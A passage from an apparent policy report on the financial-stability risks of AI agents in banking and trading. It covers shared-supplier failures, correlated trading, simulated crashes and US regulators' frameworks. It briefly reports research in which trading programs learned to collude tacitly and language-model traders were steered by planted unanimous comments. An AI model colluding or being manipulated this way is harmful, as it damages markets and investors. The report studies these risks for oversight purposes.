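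A chain of connected systems may have no obvious end. The cash forecast might influence the bank's borrowing, which affects other departments. If every connected system received the highest risk rating, a tool that reads scans would need the same controls as one that moves millions of dollars. Testing every combination of versions would also become impractical, since four agents with three possible versions each already make 81 combinations.

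A bank can avoid much of this by starting with the actions that could do serious or irreversible harm and working backwards. For each payment, staff would identify every agent and record that could change the amount, the recipient or the decision to pay. They would include the forecasting agent if the matching agent used its figures, but not if those figures only appeared in a chart for managers. Mohanty suggests a related tool, a matrix that maps risk levels against an agent's features and the likelihood that harm will spread.

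Individual agents still need to be tested when the whole chain is assessed. The results from Yu and colleagues suggest that these tests can predict much about the whole system if they include faulty input from other agents. The bank also needs someone with authority over the entire process. Seranthaiya would let accountability move to wherever risk is concentrated, but that could leave staff arguing about who was responsible when an error occurred. It would be simpler to put one manager in charge of the whole supplier payment process, with the power to change or stop any of the four agents.

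## How agent failures could spread between firms and markets

A manager who can stop all of one bank's agents has no authority over agents at other firms, and each firm can see only its own. The Financial Stability Board names four ways AI could threaten the whole financial system: dependence on a few suppliers, similar trading across firms, cyber attacks, and weak models or data. The first two matter most here because a fault that one firm could survive may reach many firms at once through them. Agents can also spread trouble by reacting to one another.

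### One supplier that many firms use

Firms that use AI depend on outside companies for cloud computing, chips, language models and data. The Financial Stability Board says these markets are often highly concentrated and that some companies operate in several of them. Key suppliers may also be located close together, so one natural disaster could affect several of them.

Suppose 40 banks, including the one in the invented example, run their invoice agents on one supplier's language model, and the supplier's service fails at 9 a.m.

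1. All 40 agents stop. None of the banks has enough clerks to process 10,000 invoices a day by hand.
2. Banks with a backup contract switch to another supplier. If the failed company served half the market and its rivals can handle 20% more than their usual load, the rivals can take on only a fifth of the displaced work.
3. The furniture company is now waiting for money from several customers at once. It asks its own bank for a loan to cover wages, and so do thousands of other companies.

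Each bank's backup plan may have looked sound, but the plans relied on the same spare capacity.

Ordinary software has already caused failures at many firms at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, airlines and hospitals. Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cited it in her June speech *Agents of change* as an example of a software fix causing disruption. She wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than they have in the past.

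A flawed model update may be harder to notice than an outage. If a supplier changed its model and the new version accepted more forged invoices, all 40 agents would keep working, but with the same new weakness.

Sharing a model matters even if that model is no worse than the alternatives. Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops their payments for a day.

| Where the risk comes from | Chance that at least one bank stops | Chance that all ten stop together |
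|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Half from a shared model, half from each bank's own systems | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% |

Each bank's own risk is about 1% in every row, so a risk manager at one bank would see no difference. The shared model even makes a year without any failure more likely. But if all ten banks stop at once, none is left to lend to their customers, as the other nine could if only one stopped. The middle row is probably the most realistic, since banks give their agents different instructions and limits. The chance of a joint failure in that row is still far higher than with unrelated models.

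### Agents that make the same trade

Agents from different suppliers can also fail together. Suppose a news service falsely reports that a retailer is under investigation, and agents at 100 investment funds read the report. Their models were trained on similar text, so the agents interpret the report the same way and sell the retailer's shares. Some funds that would normally buy after a fall use similar agents, so there are few buyers and the price drops sharply. Funds that borrowed against the shares then have to sell more of them to repay their lenders.

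Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike such decisions are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value could explain. They then compared what remained. If *N* agents' remaining decisions each have variance *σ*², and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of the group's average is:

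(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*²

Adding agents shrinks the first term, because unrelated errors cancel out, but it doesn't change the second. In the paper's data, one model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. A hundred agents with unrelated errors would have reduced the variance to about 0.0002, but with the measured correlation, no number of agents could reduce it below 0.010.

A bank may not solve this by choosing a different supplier from its competitors. Ross and colleagues found no significant sign that models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different companies. Correlation rose with the models' general ability. The evidence is limited, because the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models, but it fits other research they cite, in which more capable models agreed more often on wrong answers. If the pattern holds, firms could come to behave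 more alike by each buying the best model available.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents can cause trouble together even if they are different. Suppose someone falsely reports that a small bank is running out of cash.

1. The invoice agent holds its payments to suppliers with accounts at the small bank.
2. By 10:05 the small bank has received less money than it expected, and its own agent delays outgoing payments to save cash.
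3. Agents at other banks detect the delays, which seem to confirm the report, and hold their payments too.
4. At 10:30 managers at the first bank join a call to discuss the report. By now the small bank really is short of cash.

In a market, the same kind of loop works through prices. If every dollar of selling lowers the price enough to cause another *r* dollars of selling, and *r* is below 1, then:

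total selling = initial selling ÷ (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.9, an initial sale of $1 million leads to $10 million of selling in total. If each round takes a minute, about $6.5 million of that happens within ten minutes. If *r* is 1 or more, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or someone halts trading.

People also react to each other like this, as in a bank run. But a traditional run took days, which gave a central bank time to lend to the bank.

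### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Automated trading caused failures at this speed long before language models. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the stock market. According to a joint investigation by the US securities and futures regulators, the program was set to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the program sell faster.

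*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a crash in which the market fell about 9%, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share.

Knight Capital, a large US stock broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, old code started running again and kept sending orders that had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software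 from the other seven servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss, and the wider market kept operating. The flash crash spread because other firms' programs reacted to the first program. US regulators introduced several safeguards after these and other failures.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it could miss with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
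| Market access rule, adopted in 2010 | Makes brokers check orders against preset financial limits | Many agents that sell together, each within its limit |
| Limit Up-Limit Down, from 2013 | Keeps a stock's price within a band around its recent average, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge | A fall slow enough for the band to move with it |
| Revised market-wide circuit breakers, from 2013 | Halt US stock trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | A crash in a single stock, or trouble in payments |
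| Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014 | Makes exchanges and other key market operators test and protect their systems | Faults at AI suppliers and most brokers |

The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's controls did not meet it, and the securities regulator fined the firm $12 million. The rule applies to orders from AI agents as well as people, so it should contain many failures like Knight's if brokers follow it. It is much weaker against correlated trading, which can cause harm without any broker breaking a limit.

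### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Herding means ignoring your own information and copying other people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, tested language models on a classic herding experiment first run with finance professionals. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see how others have traded.

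*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that AI models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for professionals. Informational cascades, in which traders disregard their own clues and follow earlier trades, appeared in up to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

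The result is encouraging, but the models' behaviour depended on their instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd "optimally", copying others when this was rational. Trading firms surely want profit, so this version may be closer to practice. Rational herding can make prices more accurate on average, but it still puts many traders on the same side of the market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more under market stress, when herding would do the most harm.

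Agents that don't copy others can still sell at the same time if they interpret the same news the same way. In slides on the study, Hansen lists collusion, market concentration and reliance on similar models as other possible causes of correlated trading.

Trading programs can collude without an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learned by trial and error and could not communicate. The traders learned to compete less and earned higher profits than competition would allow. In some markets they held back because each had learned that aggressive trading would provoke retaliation, and in others because they had all learned the same overcautious habits. The study shows that collusion is possible, but not how common it would be among agents built on language models, which are much more complex than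 these programs.

### What happened in simulated markets

In further experiments, Ross and colleagues let language models trade a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more random traders with language models. It can be useful for agents to agree if they have accurate information.

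The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of AI traders alone, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders that pushed the price towards its true value fell from 100% to 42%, which is worse than chance. The test was harsh, because the comments were unanimous and also told the agents to trade on the lower value. Mixed comments did little damage.

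To study what it takes to cause a crash, Wang and Saxena first recorded how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reacted to price changes and headlines. They then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. Without agents, a false headline about an investigation lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 200 agents based on DeepSeek, the same headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in every run.

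They also simulated a crash as large as the one in 2010, but started by something other than the agents. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Market | After the false headline | In the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents, with the exchange's Limit Up-Limit Down pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents, with an automatic order freeze and loss limits outside the model | 1.1% | 9.2% |

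The exchange's pause never started in 300 headline runs across the three models, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average that sets the price band fell along with the price. The order freeze worked because it responded to the first sharp drop without waiting for a model's output.

The 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9% when agents made decisions faster, once every minute. An ordinary stop-loss, which sells a holding once the loss reaches a set level, turned 400 of 450 shocks into a fall of more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A loss limit should therefore stop an agent from trading instead of making it sell.

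The models did not all behave alike. Luna sold on the false headline but ignored price changes, so it did not deepen the 2010-sized crash. It also usually held its shares when shown two famous hoaxes, often replying that the news needed confirmation, while the other two models nearly always sold. Mixing the three models reduced the fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, but 200 mixed agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs after the false headline.

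These figures are for a thinly traded stock, and it would take more agents to crash a deeper market. Timing also matters, because when each agent followed its own schedule, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. Real agents would also differ in their goals and the size of their holdings.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders show human-like biases that together produce familiar market patterns, and suggests that regulators could steady markets by putting "cognitive guardrails" in the agents' instructions. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that this would help only a little. Giving the agents five different investor personalities cut the crash rate to 4% with 200 DeepSeek agents, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. The personality of a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall, even made Luna's agents deepen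 the 2010-sized crash. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of simulated markets, warns that it is hard to predict when agents will produce a bubble, so a regulator could not easily tell in advance which instructions were safe.

### How much agents trade today

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board found "little evidence at present" that firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Breeden likewise said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

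Small investors may be moving faster. Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage app, opened to customers' own AI agents on 27 May, two weeks before the draft. The Information reported that an agent can trade with a set amount of money without a person approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July and more than 150,000 by September, according to Wang and Saxena.

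That is still a small share of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, and an open account may hold little money or never trade. But the simulated crashes needed only a few hundred agents, or less than 0.3% of 150,000. They would all have to hold about $30,000 of the same thinly traded stock, which is unlikely on most days but could happen with a stock popular online.

### Proposed remedies

**Market-wide halts.** Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that even a short halt can help. But China suspended its market-wide circuit breaker within a week of introducing it in January 2016, after two days on which investors seemed to rush to sell before trading stopped.

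A switch that stopped only AI agents would let people keep trading, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. The switch would also stop agents that were buying. In the simulations, Gemini's agents bought some of the shares that others sold, and accurate agents kept prices close to the shares' true value.

It would make sense to begin with brokers, because they can see their customers' orders and positions and can freeze them without knowing how an agent reached its decision. In Wang and Saxena's work, such a freeze prevented crashes that the exchange's pause did not. It also stopped trading unnecessarily, on average 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms.

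Both approaches would work better in some markets than in others. Adrian (2026) warns, in a contribution to the European Central Bank's annual forum, that AI could bring faster trading to private and over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal directly with each other. These markets have no central exchange, so there may be nobody who can halt trading.

Ordinary stress tests check whether one firm could survive a shock. The Bank of England has also run system-wide exercises with several rounds, in which firms say how they would react to a shock, then respond to each other's reactions. Breeden argues that AI makes these exercises more important. A round can take people weeks, but agents could complete many in a day.

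In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study how language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare the models with simpler rule-based programs, look for causes of correlated behaviour and test interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026.

A simulation with the researchers' own agents may be weak evidence of how the agents that firms use would behave. Supervisors could give every large firm the same few dozen scenarios, have its agents respond in a test environment, and compare the answers. This would be close to the "population-level correlation audits" that Ross and colleagues propose. The exercise would be fairly cheap and could reveal a shared weakness that no firm could find alone.

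**Suppliers and recovery.** Authorities can examine an important supplier directly instead of relying on each bank's contract with it, as British and EU law already allow for some suppliers. They could check whether it has enough spare capacity and how it tests changes to its models. Breeden also raises the possibility of systems that let one bank take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme does, or requiring key firms to keep completely separate backups. These measures would help in an outage but would do little about correlated trading, since agents from well-run suppliers can still make the same mistake.

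In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board proposes indicators that authorities could track. Those for suppliers cover how critical a service is, how concentrated its market is, and how easily firms could replace it. According to the report, most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked consistent data and definitions.

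If the illustrative bank buys its invoice agent from one company and its fraud-scoring tool from another, both products may run on the same language model, and counting contracts would not reveal this. A supervisor would need to know which model each important service uses, how much work depends on that model, and how long the bank would take to switch. Correlated trading is harder to track because supervisors can see it only by comparing firms' decisions, which is another reason to run common scenarios.

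### How likely a market-wide failure is

Officials mostly describe what could happen without saying how likely it is. Breeden gives no probability, and her most immediate worry is cyber attacks, not trading agents. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warns of both a possible disorderly fall in markets and the risks of the most advanced AI. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US securities regulator, went much further in 2023, calling it "nearly unavoidable" that AI would cause a financial crisis within a decade unless regulators acted. His main reason was that many firms might rely on the same models or data.

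In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see approach", and its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not believe the financial sector was ready for a major AI incident, as Computer Weekly reported. A lack of readiness is a reason to prepare, but it is little evidence of how likely such an incident is.

There are two reasons to doubt that agent failures would spread through markets. Large firms do not trade autonomously, and models herded less than professionals in the Federal Reserve staff experiment. The alarming results come from simulations with one asset and agents that sold everything at once. None of the simulations included the people who would be watching a real market, though they would have little time to act in a crash that takes four minutes.

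A supplier failure that disrupts many firms seems the most likely of these events, because the CrowdStrike update, which involved only ordinary software, has already caused one. Retail investors already have enough agents to make a sudden crash in a single, thinly traded stock plausible. AI agents seem unlikely to crash the whole market on their own while people at large firms still approve most trades. That could change quickly, since the number of agent accounts at Robinhood more than doubled in about two months.

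## What United States financial regulators have adopted

In April 2026, US bank regulators rewrote their guidance on model risk management for the first time since 2011. They left out AI agents, although a bank would naturally look there first for requirements on them. In November, one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published a framework that does cover agents. But the OCC wrote it for its own examiners and says it sets no expectations for banks.

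### Model-risk guidance that leaves agents out

The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, issued the April guidance together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2 and the FDIC as FIL-15-2026, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA.

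The guidance defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system or approach" that turns data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring model fits this definition. The agencies say banks should generally validate a model before first using it, and put more effort into complex and important models, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank adds compensating controls. Vendor models also need validation and monitoring. The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also find it relevant.

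The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is not compulsory, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticize a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A bank that never validated its credit model could therefore face criticism only if the omission contributed to such a practice or breach.

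The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this to mean that definitive guidance would be impractical while the technology is changing so quickly. *SR 26-2 lands*, by the vendor Roval AI, points to a deeper mismatch between the guidance, which is about estimates, and agents, which take actions. A validator can check whether an estimate is accurate, but when an agent makes a payment, the bank also needs to know whether the agent had authority to make it and whether anyone can reverse it.

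The agencies' reason is only partly convincing. Detailed rules on agents would soon be outdated, but this guidance is general and unenforceable, so a few paragraphs on agents would have done little harm even if they had become outdated.

The exclusion also means that the guidance covers only part of some processes. The fraud-scoring tool in the invented invoice example produces a number from 0 to 100, so it is probably a model under the guidance. The guidance does not cover the agent that reads the score and blocks the payment. That agent blocked a genuine invoice from the furniture supplier because it had given the tool details from an old copy of the supplier file. The tool had worked properly, so validating it alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

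Banks still have to manage the risks of agents. The guidance recommends that they use their broader risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything it does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are subject to the same general expectations as the rest of a bank's business. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including agents. They had not done so by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026), and CRA still described the request as planned in July.

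### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which introduces a framework for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term covers even an agent that pays invoices. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. The OCC took its term from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October.

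Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" do, but it says in a footnote that it is committed to giving banks "a model of best practices", and a bank could reasonably read the framework as one.

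Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not decide separately how much AI risk it will accept. A wrong payment by the invoice agent would be an operational risk, just as it would be if a clerk had sent it. This spares banks a second set of committees, but it also means nobody has to add up the risks. If a bank's invoice agent, customer chatbot and loan assistant all ran on the same language model, one faulty update could cause an operational problem, a compliance problem and a credit problem, and three different managers might each see only one of the problems. The OCC says the framework may help trace such connections but does not require banks to total their AI risk.

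The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two pillars. The last column applies each pillar to the illustrative invoice agent.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which suppliers may the agent pay, and who can give it a task? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much harm could a wrong payment do? |
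| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which payments wait for a clerk, and what else can the agent's login reach? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is responsible for the agent, and who hears about its mistakes? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How would the bank pay suppliers if the agent stopped? |
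| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the spending limits still work? |

The OCC leaves most choices about testing to the bank. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bank may base the scope, strictness, frequency and independence of its tests on how important the use is. The OCC also brings back some of the model-risk principles that the April guidance did not apply to agents. It suggests adapting them to how fast a system changes, how much its behaviour varies between runs, and whether a supplier keeps updating it. These additions are sensible because, if the supplier of the invoice agent's language model released a new version every month, a yearly validation would examine only one of the twelve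 versions used that year.

The component on performance monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Suppose one invoice agent makes ten $50 errors a day, or 210 errors costing $10,500 over a month of 21 working days. A second agent makes only one error that month, a $45,000 payment to a fraudster. The second agent's error rate is 210 times lower, so a bank that reported only error rates to its managers would promote it, even though it loses more than four times as much money.

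For the more consequential or autonomous uses, the resilience component suggests that banks document and test how they would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, keep the business running, recover, and put things right for those affected. Banks are likely to neglect the testing. The illustrative bank's plan might call for clerks to take over within an hour, and a drill might show that half of them no longer have a working login to the payment system. The OCC also includes outside agents that reach a bank through the bank's own channels. If the furniture company's agent began sending thousands of payment queries an hour through the bank's supplier website, the bank would need a way to block it.

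### Ranking the invoice agent by risk

The OCC suggests that banks may classify their uses of AI by the potential consequences, how much agency they transfer to the system, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Other factors in Morrison Foerster's summary include whether an action is reversible, what the system has permission to do, and which other systems it is connected to.

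The framework includes illustrative risk tiers, which banks do not have to use. The table below instead uses the three main criteria to rank four versions of the invoice agent.

| Illustrative version | Consequences of a mistake | Agency transferred | Human oversight | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts payments for clerks to send | A bad draft, if the clerk notices | Little | Every payment | Lowest |
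| Sends payments below $500 to long-standing suppliers | Small losses, possibly many | Some | A sample of payments | Second |
| Sends 10,000 payments a day, of which 200 meet an approval trigger | Up to $50,000 on each unreviewed payment | Much | 2% of payments | Third |
| Does the same with money from customers' accounts | Customers miss rent or lose savings | Much | 2% of payments | Highest |

The language model could be identical in all four rows, so the bank can lower the risk by removing permissions or adding reviews, without changing the model. This is the most useful idea in the framework because permissions are easier to check than a model's reasoning.

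A bank can also easily skew a ranking of this kind by overstating its oversight, and it has a reason to do so if it wants fewer controls. If clerks in the first version spent four seconds on each draft, the agent would in practice be sending the payments itself and would belong near the third row. An examiner should compare the bank's classification with the approval times in its records. The ranking should also reflect connections, such as the matching agent's use of the cash forecast.

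### What an examiner can do about a bad answer

While the OCC was preparing questions on AI, it was also limiting what examiners can do with the answers. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported that on 27 August the two agencies finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back they look. The agencies want less attention on process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, also describes a higher bar for formal criticism and more responsibility for banks.

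This could make a large difference to agents, because much of the advice on them concerns process and documentation. Suppose 13 bad payments a day, averaging $2,000 each, get past the illustrative bank's clerks, and the bank recovers none of them. Over 250 working days it loses $6.5 million. If the bank has $30 billion in assets, that is about 0.02% of the total, and an examiner might struggle to call it a material financial risk. The examiner would find it even harder to criticise missing action records, since they cause no loss until something goes wrong.

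The higher bar is reasonable because examiners who spend their time on missing paperwork may overlook a bank that is running out of money. But an agent can lose money very quickly, as Knight Capital did in 45 minutes, and poor records or an untested kill switch may be the only warning. For agents that move money, examiners would do better to judge how much the agent could lose in a day than how much it has already lost.

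### What the other regulators have said

The OCC supervises national banks, which include most of the largest US banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, and their umbrella group published its own examination aid in September. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). At the Federal Reserve, vice chair Michelle Bowman has said that tools other than the model-risk guidance will govern generative and agentic AI, but this report's only source for her statement is a second-hand account from the training company AI CERTs.

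Most banks will buy their agents, so rules on suppliers matter as well. On 11 September the three federal bank agencies and the credit-union regulator proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, to replace a 2023 version that they now consider too detailed. Comments closed on 16 November. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for a supplier's actions when the supplier performs regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). That would probably cover an agent that paid customers' bills, but it is less clear that it would cover one that paid for the bank's own furniture.

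Older rules for securities firms apply whatever technology the firms use. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires firms to supervise their business (Rule 3110) and keep records (Rule 4511). *CCO Quick Reference*, an unofficial guide for compliance officers, interprets both rules as covering AI agents. That interpretation is plausible, since a broker could hardly escape a duty to supervise its trading by giving the work to software. FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 warned that agents may act beyond what the user intended, but it created no new duties.

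In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The SEC's market access rule still covers orders from AI agents. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies when they use AI. The Treasury has backed a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry non-profit, developed for financial firms.

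The OCC has also commented on AI in its twice-yearly risk reports. In December 2025 it warned that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The spring 2026 report supported agentic AI as a way to modernise the financial system, according to Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). It also described AI as "significantly transforming" the cyber threats that banks face, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Cautious banks may therefore be unsure whether examiners will be more concerned if they use agents or if they don't.

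| Item | Kind | Effect on a firm that uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Rule | Brokers must check agents' orders against preset limits |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 4511 | Rule | Brokers must supervise their business and keep records |
| OCC and FDIC standards of August 2026 | Rule, aimed at examiners | Formal criticism becomes harder |
| Model-risk guidance of April 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Covers the conventional models an agent uses, but not the agent |
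| Supplier guidance of September 2026 | Proposed guidance | Would confirm that banks answer for their suppliers |
| OCC framework; state examiners' playbook | Examiner aid | Shows what examiners may ask |
| FINRA's 2025 report; CFTC staff reminder; OCC risk reports | Commentary | None directly |
| Cyber Risk Institute framework | Voluntary framework | None, unless the firm adopts it |

The binding rules in this table for firms come from securities regulation, and none was written for AI agents. Bank regulators have issued only guidance and examiner aids, so a broker's trading agent faces firmer limits than a bank's payment agent.

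### Flexible supervision or a missing standard

Supporters of this approach can point out that advice can be updated much faster than a formal rule. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks existing tools can handle much of this oversight. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners can already use some of them to make sure AI systems operate safely.

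*Agent Risk Management*, an essay by a practitioner, suggests how banks could apply the 2011 guidance to agents. The guidance in effect set out three questions about any model: whether the approach is sound, whether the results support the intended use, and whether the bank monitors the model over time. For an agent, the first question has to cover its tools, permissions and human checkpoints as well as the model. The bank then sets its own thresholds, shows its results, and explains why an informed outsider would find them reasonable.

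Critics see the same freedom as a problem. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, and the bank will have to answer. Suppose two banks run the same invoice agent, and one tolerates a bad payment in every 1,000 while the other tolerates one in 10,000. If an examiner thinks the first bank is careless, neither the examiner nor the bank has a published figure to cite, and a different examiner might take a different view next year.

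The OCC's framework answers part of this complaint, since banks can now read the questions in advance, though they still won't know which answers are good enough. Lawyers are already using it to advise banks. Less than two weeks after it appeared, Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli advised banks to keep a record of each AI tool's permissions, its access to customer data and the people able to switch it off, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026). Banks that follow such advice will be acting on a document the OCC does not expect them to use.

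Enforcement does little to settle the dispute. Bank examination findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether examiners have criticised any AI agents. The SEC's best-known AI cases are about advertising. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. The Knight Capital case is the more useful precedent, though it involved ordinary software. A rule already required preset limits on orders, so the SEC could fine the firm for inadequate controls without having to argue about how its software worked.

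That case favours a few fixed requirements for agents that move money, such as a daily loss limit outside the agent's control and a maximum time for shutting it down. Neither would become outdated when a new model is released. The case for flexibility is stronger on testing methods and error rates, where nobody yet knows the right numbers. The OCC could still publish the range of thresholds its examiners find, without naming the banks. A bank that tolerated ten times as many bad payments as its peers would then know that it needed to explain the difference.

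## What financial regulators elsewhere have adopted

None of the six jurisdictions below appears to have a binding financial rule written specifically for AI agents. A daily loss limit and a maximum shutdown time would suit any agent that moves money, but they are as hard to find in other countries' rules as in American ones. Singapore and Australia have published supervisory expectations that cover agents. The United Kingdom and the European Union mostly apply binding rules on technology in general, some of them strict. For example, a firm whose agent trades shares in either place already needs a kill switch.

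| Jurisdiction and main texts | Do they name agents? | Testing, monitoring and stopping | Cascading failures | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: AI guidelines, October 2026 | They cover all AI; guidance on agents may follow | Risk management across the AI life cycle | Mainly through supplier risk | No, an expectation |
| Australia: letter to firms, April 2026 | Yes | Assessment before release, continuous monitoring, triggers for action | Supplier failures, including systemic ones | The letter is not, but the standards behind it are |
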